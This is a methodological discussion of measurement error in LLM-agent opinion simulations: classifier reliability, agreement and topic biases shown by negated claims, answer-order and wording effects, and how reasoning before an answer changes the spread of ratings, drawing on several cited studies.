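Chuang and colleagues report an average D of 0.27 and an average B of -1.70 for the five science topics under false framing, with full memories and no instruction to favour one's own beliefs. If all five groups had agreed on -2, misreading would produce an average B of -1.94, so at least some of the real groups probably ended elsewhere. But if four groups had agreed on -2 and one on -1, misreading would produce an average B of -1.74 and an average D of 0.20. The reported D has a standard error of 0.11, so the recorded spread is compatible with complete agreement inside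 every group.

A single run can be just as ambiguous. With summarized memories, the group that discussed the global-warming conspiracy ended with a B of -1.90 and a D of 0.30, which is what nine agents at -2 and one at -1 would give. Perhaps one agent really was less certain than the others, or perhaps the classifier misread one report. (These figures also show that the final D divides by ten agents rather than nine. On that formula, the starting spread is 1.41, not the stated 1.49.)

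These calculations treat the coders' majority as correct, although some of the 17 disagreements may be the coders' mistakes. They also use few reports. One error in 17 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 27 percent, and the corresponding D in a large group ranges from 0.10 to 0.44. The high value for +1 depends heavily on the two reports that the classifier put on the wrong side.

They also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for agents that read one another's tweets and repeat the same phrases. If the classifier misread a common phrase in the same way for all ten agents, D would stay at 0 and B would be off by a full point. If errors are independent, B is fairly accurate. In a group that agreed on -1, misreading would typically move B by about 0.16 in one run and by about 0.04 in an average over 15 topics.

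Misreading affects D much less when opinions really differ. Across the whole validation sample, the coders' scores have a standard deviation of 1.38 and the classifier's 1.40. Random errors mainly make groups in close agreement look more varied than they are, so they can't explain the finding that agents converge and may have led the study to understate it. But small differences in D between groups that have nearly converged may come entirely from the scoring.

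### Would the agents have rated themselves better?

Chuang and colleagues say the classifier was more reliable than the agents' self-ratings, but they base this only on looking through a random sample of responses. The table contains no self-ratings, so it can't support the comparison.

If reliability was judged by whether the self-rating or the classifier's score better matched the agent's written reasoning, the classifier had an advantage, because its whole task is to match that reasoning. A self-rating that departed from the text would count as an error even if it predicted the agent's next tweet more accurately.

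A fair comparison would collect a self-rating after each report and have the classifier and human coders score the report without seeing that rating. It would then calculate kappa against the human scores for both the self-rating and the classifier's score, and test which of the two better predicts what the agent writes next. Until someone runs this test on current models, the 2023 remark reasonably explains the researchers' choice but is not evidence that other studies should make the same one.

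### Checks of newer scorers

Later studies often use a language model as the judge, and some check it with another model. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated agents discuss a factual question while none, one or three of them push a false answer. After each round, the other agents answer the question privately in one sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels each answer as supporting the true answer, the false answer, a mixture or neither. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a different company, relabelled 200 of these answers. When the sample was weighted to represent the full set, the two models agreed on 87.5 percent of answers, with a kappa of 0.82.

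Huang and colleagues also worked out what the disagreements would do to their main result. If sₗ is the share of answers to which the first judge gave label l, and qₗ is the proportion of those that the second judge considers false, the corrected share of false answers is:

corrected share = Σₗ sₗ qₗ

Suppose the first judge labels 60 percent of answers false. If the second judge confirms 95 percent of those and relabels 5 percent of the rest as false, the corrected share is 57 + 2 = 59 percent. In the actual study, with three attackers present, this correction lowered the share of agents that ended with the false answer from 60.5 to 57.8 percent, so the choice of judge matters little for this result.

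This correction is more useful than a kappa alone because it is in the same units as the finding. It assumes that the second judge would relabel answers at the same rates in every round and condition. It also can't reveal mistakes that both models make, and no human reader took part. Misreadings of the private answers are probably rare, since an answer such as "Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies" leaves little to interpret. But the check covers only these answers, which the study compares with public chat messages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are harder to label and that their judge may miss implicit support for the false answer.

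*DEBATE* used GPT-5 mini to score the public tweets. To test whether their conclusions depended on that choice, Chuang and colleagues checked the results with Gemini 3 Pro as a second judge and with labels assigned by people. Both checks showed the same overall pattern, in which agents came closer to the human participants when their model had been trained on human discussions.

The scorer in this study must also work equally well on tweets by people and by agents. If it mistook the polite style of language models for moderate opinion, agents would appear to converge more than people even if they didn't. A second language model might make the same mistake, so the human labels are the stronger check. The agents' private ratings, which need no scorer, provide further evidence of excessive convergence.

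Another check in *DEBATE* shows why raw agreement can mislead. Before scoring opinions, a model decides whether each text is coherent and relevant. When two people judged 400 messages on the same criteria, they agreed on 96.8 percent of them, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 71 percent, the rate expected if each person independently accepted about 82 percent of the messages. The model agreed with human judgment on about 90 percent of a separate, much larger sample. If chance agreement was equally high there, the model's kappa would be only about 0.66.

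Probine and colleagues tested their text-similarity scores on 100 messages about climate change written by Llama 3.1 agents. They rated how strongly each writer agreed that human activities cause climate change, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared the ratings with the scores using a polyserial correlation, which treats the five ratings as ranges of a continuous underlying opinion. They describe the correlation as moderate. The scores identified strong agreement well but were noisier for sceptical messages.

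Scepticism is often indirect. One of the study's sample posts argues that natural variability may be underrated, "complicating attempts to attribute climate change solely to human activities". It shares most of its vocabulary with the mainstream view and doesn't deny that humans contribute. If the formula scores such posts too close to the middle, sceptical agents will seem to move away from their starting positions as soon as they begin to post. That could inflate the study's main finding, that agents are pulled towards an opinion that depends on the model and topic. The validation shows that the scores for sceptical posts are noisy, but noise alone doesn't establish that they are shifted towards the middle.

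Probine and colleagues also changed the reference texts for and against each claim. Scores from different versions remained strongly correlated, although less so for Qwen3 agents discussing vaccines. The changes mainly stretched or compressed the scale, which leaves the order of the agents largely intact but alters the recorded spread. If a new reference text doubles all the scores, for example, D doubles too. Values of D from topics with different reference texts are therefore comparable only once the scores are on a common scale.

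### Errors that come before the reading

A recorded score can go wrong before anyone reads the report. The error from classical test theory can be split into two parts:

X = T + W + R

Here T is the average score that perfectly read reports would receive if the agent answered the same question many times, W is the difference between this report's perfectly read score and that average, and R is the reading error. Human coding can be used to estimate R but not W, because the classifier and the coders all read the same report.

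High agreement between a classifier and human readers doesn't show that an agent would give the same answer again. If Ruth doubted the Moon landings in one answer and accepted them in the next, with nothing said in between, a perfect classifier would record both answers correctly and reach a kappa of 1. Similarly, coders might all choose +2 for the self-contradictory report that Chuang and colleagues list under that score, because it ends by endorsing the conspiracy theory, but the agent might still end on the scientific consensus the next time it was asked.

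## Experiments that change the wording or the answer options

In the formula X = T + W + R, T is the average answer to a particular question, so rewording the question can change T. Researchers look for such changes by giving an agent two versions of a question that should produce either the same opinion or exactly opposite opinions, and comparing the scores.

### A claim and its opposite

Chuang and colleagues used such pairs to get their uneven results, an average B of -1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones. In one run, for example, Theory XYZ is that US astronauts never landed on the Moon, and in another it is that they did.

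Two quantities can describe such a pair of results. Let t be the group's stance, meaning how strongly it favours the truth, and let a be a constant tilt that moves every answer in the same direction, whatever the claim:

B for the true claim = t + a

B for the false claim = −t + a

Half the sum of the two results gives the tilt, a, and half the difference gives the stance, t. For the reported averages, t is about 0.93 and a is about -0.41. The negative tilt means these groups tended to reject claims, which is the reverse of agreement bias. A researcher who had used only the false claims would have put the stance at 1.33, compared with 0.52 using only the true claims.

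The study's other results allow the same calculation:

| Simulations | B, false claims | B, true claims | t | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all 15 topics | -1.33 | 0.52 | 0.93 | -0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, science | -1.70 | 0.60 | 1.15 | -0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, history | -1.12 | 0.22 | 0.67 | -0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | -1.16 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, all topics, strong instruction to favour own beliefs | -0.90 | -0.10 | 0.40 | -0.50 |
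| GPT-4, science | -1.48 | 1.00 | 1.24 | -0.24 |
| Vicuna-33B, all topics, summarized memory | -0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

(The three GPT-3.5 topic groups average 0.67 on true claims, not the 0.52 reported for all topics. With 0.67, t would be 1.00 and a would be -0.33.)

The tilt varies across topics and models. It is absent for common-sense topics, such as the colour of the sky, and slightly positive for Vicuna. However, each topic group contains only five topics, and the standard errors of B are as high as 0.56, so the difference between science and common sense may be due to chance. With the strong instruction to favour their own beliefs, the agents on average leaned against the false claims and also slightly against the true ones.

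These estimates of t and a are only illustrative, because several pairs are not exact negations. An agent can reject both the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and the claim that he was born in Hawaii without contradicting itself. In the global-warming pair, the false version adds a government conspiracy and the true version adds that the climate is warming rapidly. The agents also talked to one another between measurements, so the final tilt can be much larger than the tilt in any single answer. If an agent is slightly too ready to reject a claim, it stores its doubts in memory and tweets them, and the other agents respond.

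The ends of the scale can also hide a tilt. On global warming, the GPT-3.5 groups with full memories finished at exactly -2 and +2, the lowest and highest possible scores, which gives a tilt of zero.

Chuang and colleagues speculate that training focused more on making the model refute false information than on making it endorse true information. This would fit the pattern across topics, since developers have more reason to train a model against flat-Earth theories than against the idea that fire is cold. The phrase "theory that claims" may also invite doubt, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it also appears in the common-sense topics, where the tilt was absent. The study's significance tests don't distinguish between these explanations. They show only that groups agreed more with true claims than with false ones, which establishes a positive t but gives no information about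 a.

### Agreement bias and real influence

Brockers and colleagues wrote twelve statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "Abortions should be legal", and negated each one by adding "not". The topics range from questions with a scientific consensus to matters of taste. Each of six language models played both partners in a discussion, 25 times for every combination of the partners' starting opinions.

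The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model, which estimates how large each of several effects is likely to be, given the changes of opinion they observed. For an agent with opinion x, the model predicts this change over one round:

expected change = α(y − x) + β₁(±b − x) + β₂(2 − x) + β₃(z − x)

Each term pulls the agent towards some point on the scale, and the pull is stronger the further away the agent is:

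- **Interaction**, α(y − x), pulls the agent towards its partner's current opinion y. This is the influence that a simulation of opinion change is meant to study.
- **Topic bias**, β₁(±b − x), pulls it towards the language model's own default opinion b on the topic. When the statement is negated, b changes sign.
- **Agreement bias**, β₂(2 − x), pulls it towards "strongly agree", whether or not the statement is negated. A negative β₂ pushes it away from agreement.
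- **Anchoring bias**, β₃(z − x), applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it towards the opening speaker's initial opinion z. It can also be negative.

Every pull fades over the rounds at its own rate. The model allows for random variation as well.

The negated statements separate topic bias from agreement bias. Suppose b is 1, β₂ is a quarter of β₁, and both pulls fade at the same rate. Once two agents agree, interaction no longer moves them. If anchoring is also negligible, they settle where the two remaining pulls balance, at 1.2 for the original statement and -0.4 for its negation. In the earlier notation, the stance t is 0.8 and the tilt a is 0.4. A researcher who used only the original statement would have recorded fairly strong agreement and could not have known how much of it was bias.

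The table shows the fitted strengths for each model. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the average tilt when the models rated the twelve statements and their negations without a persona or a discussion.

| Model | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Anchoring bias | Tilt a when asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | -0.036 | 0.04 |
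| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | -0.015 | -0.035 | -0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | -0.015 | 0.07 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | -0.002 | -0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | -0.013 | -0.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | -0.001 | -0.007 | -0.66 |

The strengths of different terms are not directly comparable, because they multiply different distances and fade at different speeds. Brockers and colleagues therefore standardized each effect by multiplying its strength by the standard deviation of the distance it acts on and dividing by the standard deviation of all observed changes. By this measure, topic bias was the most important effect overall. Interaction usually came second and tended to overtake topic bias in GPT-4o mini and Grok. Agreement bias was about as large as the other two in Llama, moderate in the two Mixtral models, and negative in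 Qwen. Its 95 percent intervals for GPT-4o mini and Grok include zero.

Anchoring bias was negative in every model except DolphinMixtral, where it was close to zero. It also predicted very little on its own. In five of the models, agreement bias faded within about one round. In DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to give more diverse opinions, it hardly faded over the five rounds. On questions of taste, that model's agents leaned towards agreeing with both a statement and its negation.

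GPT-4o mini and Grok changed their opinions less than the other models, so all the pulls on them were small, including the pull of the partner. Their results therefore don't show that newer and more capable models are free of the problem. Brockers and colleagues also point out that these two models differ from the others in more than capability, for example in their training and in how they are hosted.

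Grok's answers outside the discussions are a stronger reason for caution. They leaned towards disagreement, with a score of -1, on both the statement that social media has a positive impact on society and the negated version. Its answers also disagreed with both versions of the statements on artificial intelligence, modern art, and morality and God. The negated statement about God is awkwardly worded, but leaving it out only reduces Grok's average tilt from -0.66 to -0.58.

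A tilt of this size is compatible with an agreement bias near zero, because the Bayesian model explains changes of opinion. If every answer is 0.66 too low, the error disappears when one answer is subtracted from the next. A constant tilt affects the fitted model only through the point towards which opinions move, and Grok's opinions barely moved. The tilt may also differ when Grok plays a persona. Still, a study that reports B, the average final opinion, should check for tilt in the scores as well as in the changes.

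### The order of the answers

The query used by Brockers and colleagues always lists "strongly disagree" first and "strongly agree" last, so a model that prefers the last option would appear to have agreement bias. Such a preference is plausible. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which presents a set of tests for authoritarian attitudes in language models, mentions it among the known problems with multiple-choice questions.

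Such a preference would change the result for Ruth Keller, the invented librarian. Her model gave the answers from -2 to +2 probabilities of 10, 45, 25, 15 and 5 percent, for an expected value of -0.40. Suppose that being last on the list raises an option's score z by 1, which multiplies its weight by about 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Her expected value is then -0.21 when +2 is last and -0.63 when -2 is last. Reversing the list shifts her expected value by about 0.42 points, but the average of the two versions, -0.42, is close to the original value.

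Studies report such shifts on scales of different lengths, so comparing the figures requires converting them to a common scale. The scale from -2 to +2 is four points long, so Ruth's shift would be about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Testing a claim and its negation with the answers in both orders separates agreement bias from a preference for the last option. Suppose an agent scores 1.2 on a claim and -0.4 on its negation when "strongly agree" comes last, and 0.8 and -0.8 when it comes first. The stance, half the difference between the two scores, is 0.8 in both orders. The tilt, their average, is 0.4 in the original order and 0 in the reversed one. Agreement bias is the average of the two tilts, 0.2, and the other 0.2 of the original tilt comes from the preference for the last option.

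In the 2023 simulation by Chuang and colleagues, only the opinion classifier receives a list of answers. If it were biased toward the last option, +2, it would score reports too high, but the comparison with human coders showed no such tendency.

### The same changes on factual and opinion questions

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested seven kinds of change on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The models answered at temperature 0 and had to choose exactly one option. For each question and kind of change, the researchers calculated consistency, the share of versions that produced the most common answer:

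| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Consistency across all seven changes averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. In a statistical analysis that accounted for repeated answers to the same question, the type of question and the kind of change both affected consistency, and the effect of a change depended on the type of question.

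The figures for option order look alarming but are hard to interpret. Kamal and colleagues describe translating substituted labels back to the original options, but for reordered options they say only that they tracked the correct answer where one existed, and opinion questions have none. If they compared letters without translating them back, a model that always chose "agree" would have seemed inconsistent because "agree" kept moving to a different letter, while a model that always chose B would have seemed perfectly consistent, whatever B stood for.

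The size of the figures adds to this doubt. A model that guessed at random among four options would reach an average consistency of 0.53 over four orderings, because random guesses often coincide. More orderings would lower this value, but 0.328 is still surprisingly low and suggests that the recorded answers changed systematically with the order of the options. This would happen if the models chose by position and the researchers compared content, or if the models chose by content and the researchers compared letters. In the second case, the relatively high score of the Qwen models would indicate that they favored particular letters.

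The other six rows don't have this problem. Without option order, average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions, so opinions were still slightly less stable.

Changes to labels and layout altered opinion answers more often than changes to the words did, even though labels and layout have no bearing on what anyone believes. In an extreme example described earlier, renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" reversed many moral preferences. But not every change of label matters. Brockers and colleagues asked for answers from 1 to 5 and converted them to the scale from -2 to +2. They saw no qualitative difference when they used the -2 to +2 scale in the question itself. They also rewrote the sentence that tells the agent to reply with just a number, which hardly changed the fitted effects for Llama, the only model in this check.

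Kamal and colleagues' paraphrases rewrote the instruction, such as how to choose an option, and none of the seven changes was a negation. The small effect of paraphrasing in the table therefore doesn't show that the wording of a claim is unimportant. In their measure, a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" also counts as much as a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers whose simulation records opinions from -2 to +2 need the average shift in points as well.

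These models also did not play personas, and playing one can affect how stable a model's answers are. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to answer World Values Survey questions as a member of various groups, such as Germans or conservatives. The persona instructions made its answers less varied and often reduced them to a single option. An agent that almost always picks the same option may still pick it after a small change in wording, but if a change does make it switch, the recorded opinion shifts abruptly.

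### Why more agents don't solve the problem

Averaging over many agents reduces errors that differ from one agent to the next, but it may not reduce wording effects, because all agents usually receive the same question. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in simulated market research. They created 100 shoppers with different ages, incomes and occupations, and had ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen3 families play them. Each shopper read a customer's message about buying sneakers or boots and was asked to say, yes or no, if they would be interested in the product. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the sneaker message and 25 of the boot message.

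Let pᵢ be the usual probability that shopper i says yes, and pᵢⱼ the probability after reading version j. The study describes the effect of wording on the log-odds of a yes:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The term uⱼ is a shift that version j causes in every shopper, and εᵢⱼ is a shift specific to one shopper and one version. ρ is the share of the wording variance that comes from uⱼ. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for nine of the ten models. The tenth always answered yes, so it had no variation to analyse.

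If σ² is the total wording variance for one agent, the variance left in the average of N agents who each answer M versions is:

wording variance of the average = (σ²/M) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If ρ is 0.4, asking ten agents a question in one wording leaves 46 percent of the original wording variance. Using a thousand agents only reduces this to 40 percent, while using five wordings with ten agents reduces it to about 9 percent.

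Ignoring the shared shift can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist. Helm and Priebe divided the sneaker messages into two random halves and compared the answers as if they concerned different products. A common test, which treats the shoppers as independent, should have found a difference in 5 percent of comparisons. Excluding the model that always answered yes, the test found a difference in 31 to 71 percent of comparisons with 50 shoppers, ten versions per half and five repeated answers to each version.

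Their alternative treats each pair of message versions as one observation:

1. For each pair, calculate the average difference between the answers to the two messages over all agents.
2. Average these differences over all pairs.
3. Randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference and calculate the average again, many times.
4. Find the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

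In the same comparison of sneakers with sneakers, this test found a difference in 2 to 8 percent of cases, close to the intended 5 percent. The test needs enough wordings to form at least six pairs if it is to give a result at the 5 percent level. Five pairs have only 32 possible combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, when all combinations are counted.

For a fixed number of calls to the model, adding wordings also helped more than adding repetitions. With 50 shoppers played by the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49 percent of trials when it used five wordings repeated 20 times each, and in every trial when it used 20 wordings repeated five times each. Helm and Priebe studied yes-or-no answers, but the test can also use average ratings.

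In simulations of opinion change, how much the question's wording biases a result depends on what is compared. If two groups of agents receive the same question and only one group is told to favour its own beliefs, the shift caused by the wording largely cancels, though the result may still apply only to that wording. If the questions differ, as they do between true and false claims, the shift stays in the comparison. Chuang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by basing their test of framing on differences between topics. They had 15 such differences, and treating every agent as a separate observation would have greatly exaggerated the evidence.

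However, asking a question in several wordings doesn't remove the effect of the choice of language model. Answers from the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favored sneakers, while those from the Qwen model of the same size favored boots.

### Forced choices and free answers

The answer format can also determine whether there is an opinion to record. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that offers four degrees of agreement or disagreement and no neutral answer. They found that most earlier studies using the test had forced language models to pick an option, and that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. The answers also changed with the phrase used to force a choice, with paraphrases of the question, and when the models could write freely.

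Those results come from models that are now several generations old. Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models, among them GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared four ways of measuring authoritarian attitudes. The models rated statements from 15 questionnaires, discussed the same statements in their own words, chose what to do in invented situations, and did ordinary writing tasks on political topics. All the models agreed substantially with authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but authoritarian views were much less common in the writing tasks.

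This drop can't be attributed to the format alone, because the tasks also differ in content. A request for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics may give a model less opportunity to endorse authority than a request to rate a sentence about law and order. Safety training might also have taught models to avoid such views in realistic tasks. In Olmo 3, the one model with published intermediate versions, the version before instruction training already had a low rate in the writing tasks, so training can't be the main explanation for that model.

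The free discussion of questionnaire statements is a closer comparison because it uses the same statements as the fixed ratings. But the models also had to reason step by step, which they didn't do for the fixed ratings, so the answer format wasn't the only change. Three other language models judged the free answers, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. The estimated share of authoritarian answers was 22.5 percent for GPT-5 mini (95 percent interval 11 to 47 percent) and 52.4 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast (34 to 100 percent). The intervals are wide partly because they allow for errors by the judges.

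Free answers are also hard to score precisely. When Einwiller and colleagues annotated answers by hand, the exact point on the scale was sometimes ambiguous, so they recorded only whether each answer expressed agreement or disagreement. The same problem arises in simulations that score free reports from -2 to +2. Requiring the agent to choose a rating avoids this problem, but an agent that would have answered "it depends" also gets a number, and nothing shows that the number misrepresents its opinion.

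### Do people react to wording in the same way?

People's answers also depend on wording, so one could argue that an agent whose answers do the same is a realistic participant. Survey researchers have documented these effects for decades, often by giving different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. In a well-known example, people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Such effects can shift a whole population's average, so the shared shift that Helm and Priebe found is not unique to language models.

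The argument works only if agents react to the same changes as people, and in the same direction. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023) with pairs of survey questions based on changes known to affect people's answers. The nine models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. They also reacted to changes, such as misspelled words, that don't significantly affect people's answers.

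Later studies differ on some details. In the experiments by Kamal and colleagues, spelling mistakes were among the least disruptive changes, but the study had no human participants for comparison. Brockers and colleagues found that three of their six models tended to agree with statements, as people do in surveys, while Qwen tended to disagree. Five of the models also had a negative anchoring bias, whereas people tend to stay too close to the first opinion they hear. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also found that some models leaned towards disagreement in moral dilemmas.

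An agent can therefore be as sensitive to wording as a person and still simulate people poorly. If it leans towards "no" where people lean towards "yes", its bias makes a simulation less realistic. To show that a wording effect is human-like, researchers would have to ask comparable people and agents both versions of the question. Brockers and colleagues leave a comparison with real human discussions for future work.

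## Experiments that add reasoning before the answer

Asking an agent for reasons before it answers adds the reasons it writes to the context for its answer. They can therefore change the answer, just as rewording the question can.

### What changes when the reasons come first

Let x be the context, r the reasons and y the rating. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability of a rating is

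p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) · p(y|r,x)

The sum is over every text of reasons the model could write. Each term is the probability that the model writes that text, multiplied by the probability of the rating once the text is in the context. A model that answers immediately computes its rating probabilities directly from x, and these may differ from the probabilities given by the sum.

When Ruth Keller, the invented librarian, answered without reasoning, her expected value was -0.40 and the variance of her answers was 1.04. Suppose that she now reasons first. In 70 percent of her texts she focuses on the signals from the Moon, and the model then answers -1 in 80 percent of cases and -2 or 0 in 10 percent each. In the other 30 percent she focuses on the suspicious photographs, and the model then answers +1 in 70 percent of cases, 0 in 20 percent and +2 in 10 percent. Over all texts, her expected value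 is -0.43 and the variance is 0.99, so both have hardly changed. But about 77 percent of the variance now comes from which kind of text the model wrote, and the rest comes from which number it chose afterward.

Reasoning before the answer creates a problem for Brockers and colleagues' method, which computes an expected value from the answer probabilities, because those probabilities now depend on the one text the model has just written. For Ruth, the method would return -1.0 or +0.9, each with low entropy, and never -0.43. To recover -0.43, a researcher has to sample many texts and average the results. At temperature 0 the model writes the same text each time, probably about the signals, so Ruth always ends at -1.

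Like Cau and colleagues, some researchers ask for the answer first, so that the reasons can only justify it. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), agents write a rating from 0 to 4 and then a short paragraph of reasons. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) asks for an opinion of 1 or -1 followed by a public message of at most 25 words, and tells the agent not to give private reasoning. In both designs, the reasons can still affect the agent's next answer, because the next prompt includes its earlier justification and sometimes those of other agents.

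A small pilot in *Personas Are Not People* (2026) measured how the answer format affects the spread of ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how appealing something was to a persona, 20 times for each of eight combinations of persona and context, at temperature 0.7. It gave a bare rating, brief reasoning followed by a rating, or free text ending in a rating. Bare ratings varied least. With brief reasoning, the mean variance was 0.164 (95 percent interval 0.098 to 0.224), about 37 percent of the way from the bare-rating variance to the free-text variance. The pilot may have exaggerated the difference because the researchers had picked five of the eight combinations after seeing 20 identical bare ratings in an earlier pilot.

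The extra variance is error for a researcher who wants the same agent to give the same answer twice. But a rating that never changes can hide a real shift in opinion. If Ruth's model always outputs -1 when she leans towards doubt, her recorded opinion will stay the same while her doubts grow.

Direct answers can also exaggerate whichever view is more common. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers mixed from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. A model that mirrored a mixture with 70 percent Democratic answers would side with the Democrats on 70 percent of the questions where it sided with either group. The models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the mixture when they answered directly, but stayed close to that share when they reasoned first. The exaggeration also appeared in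 the full answer probabilities, so it did not come only from counting each model's most likely answer. Varied reasons may have kept the answers from converging on the majority view, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also concerns opinions learned in training rather than from a persona.

### Reasoning that no one asked for

A fair comparison needs a condition in which the model does not reason. Many recent models reason even when the prompt forbids explanations, so a study may be comparing hidden reasoning alone with hidden plus visible reasoning.

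Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, ran two tests that illustrate the problem. They asked models to answer questions from the International Social Survey Programme in the role of 5,000 real respondents. For each respondent, the model received a profile with more than 40 characteristics, and its accuracy was the share of its answers that matched the respondent's own. One test dropped the instruction to justify each answer in six to ten sentences. The other turned off the "thinking mode" of two Qwen3 models, in which they reason at length before replying.

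The study's printed example of an answer without a required reason still contains a long passage of thinking. The two tests also share the same standard condition. They therefore appear to cover three of the four possible combinations:

| Model | Thinking and required reason | Thinking only | Required reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

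Random guessing would be 22.1 percent accurate. Requiring a reason lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger, while thinking raised it by 0.5 and 0.9. The effects were larger on some topics. For the smaller model, thinking raised accuracy by 2.7 points on questions about the family and lowered it by 2.1 points on questions about citizenship. The experiment did not test answers with neither thinking nor a reason, so it cannot show how writing a reason affects a model that would not otherwise reason.

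The printed examples also contain two kinds of reasoning. The respondent is a retired Lithuanian woman, and the question is how important it is always to vote. In its thinking, the model refers to her as "she" and infers from her having voted in the last election that she will probably call it very important. The reason the model is required to give is written in the first person and describes voting as a civic duty. In the thinking, then, the model predicts another person's answer, whereas the agents in the 2023 simulation reasoned in character. Results for thinking modes may therefore not apply to that design.

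Models can also skip reasoning when a reasoning setting is on. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rate how likely various conclusions were, 30 times per item, and got almost identical scores each time. At low and medium reasoning effort, every reply used exactly ten tokens, including any hidden reasoning. The model, or software in front of it, may have classified the questions as too simple to need reasoning. Researchers should report token counts as well as the setting, since the setting alone might lead them to describe such answers as reasoned.

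Varying a model's reasoning effort may make little difference. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that simulated survey answers matched those of real people about equally often at low, medium and high effort.

### Predicting what individual people answered

The largest comparison of answer formats comes from Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*. They generated 32 million simulated answers with eight methods and ten open-weight models, counting two Qwen3 models once with and once without built-in reasoning. Each model received a description of a real survey participant and had to predict that person's answer. Three of the methods matter most here:

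- **Direct choice.** The model must return one of the valid answers in a fixed format.
- **Reasons, then choice.** The format is the same, but the model first fills in a field for its reasoning.
- **Free text, then classification.** The model answers without restrictions, and a second call to the same model turns the text into one of the valid answers.

The study scored predictions with the F1 measure. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of predictions of that answer that were right with the share of people giving that answer whom the model identified. The scores are then averaged over the possible answers, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A regression estimated how much each method added to F1 compared with simply reading the probabilities of the model's first token:

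| Survey | What the model predicted | Direct choice | Reasons, then choice | Free text, then classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Vote, 3 options | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| Germany, 2017 | Vote, 9 options | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Germany, 2025 | Vote, 10 options | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| United States, 2021 | Seven opinions, 5-point scale | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.037 |

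Direct choice did slightly better than reasoning on all three votes but worse on the opinion scale. When Ahnert and colleagues put the four surveys on a common scale, the two methods performed almost equally, at 1.535 for direct choice and 1.576 for reasoning. Reasoning therefore did not improve predictions of individuals overall.

The exception matters because the 2021 survey, which asks about social and cultural change and has an ordinal scale, most resembles a simulation of opinion change. Built-in reasoning produced the same pattern. By the study's regression estimates, it raised F1 on this survey by 0.028 for the smaller Qwen3 model and by 0.036 for the larger, but it did not help either model predict any of the three votes.

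One possible reason is that a vote often follows directly from a profile that includes party and ideology, whereas an opinion on cultural change takes more reasoning to predict. But the 2021 survey differs from the others in several ways, including its topic, its scale and its small sample of 500 people, so the scale may not be the cause. The predictions were also poor. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the regression estimates accuracy on this survey at about 21 percent with direct choice and 23 percent with reasoning, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five answers.

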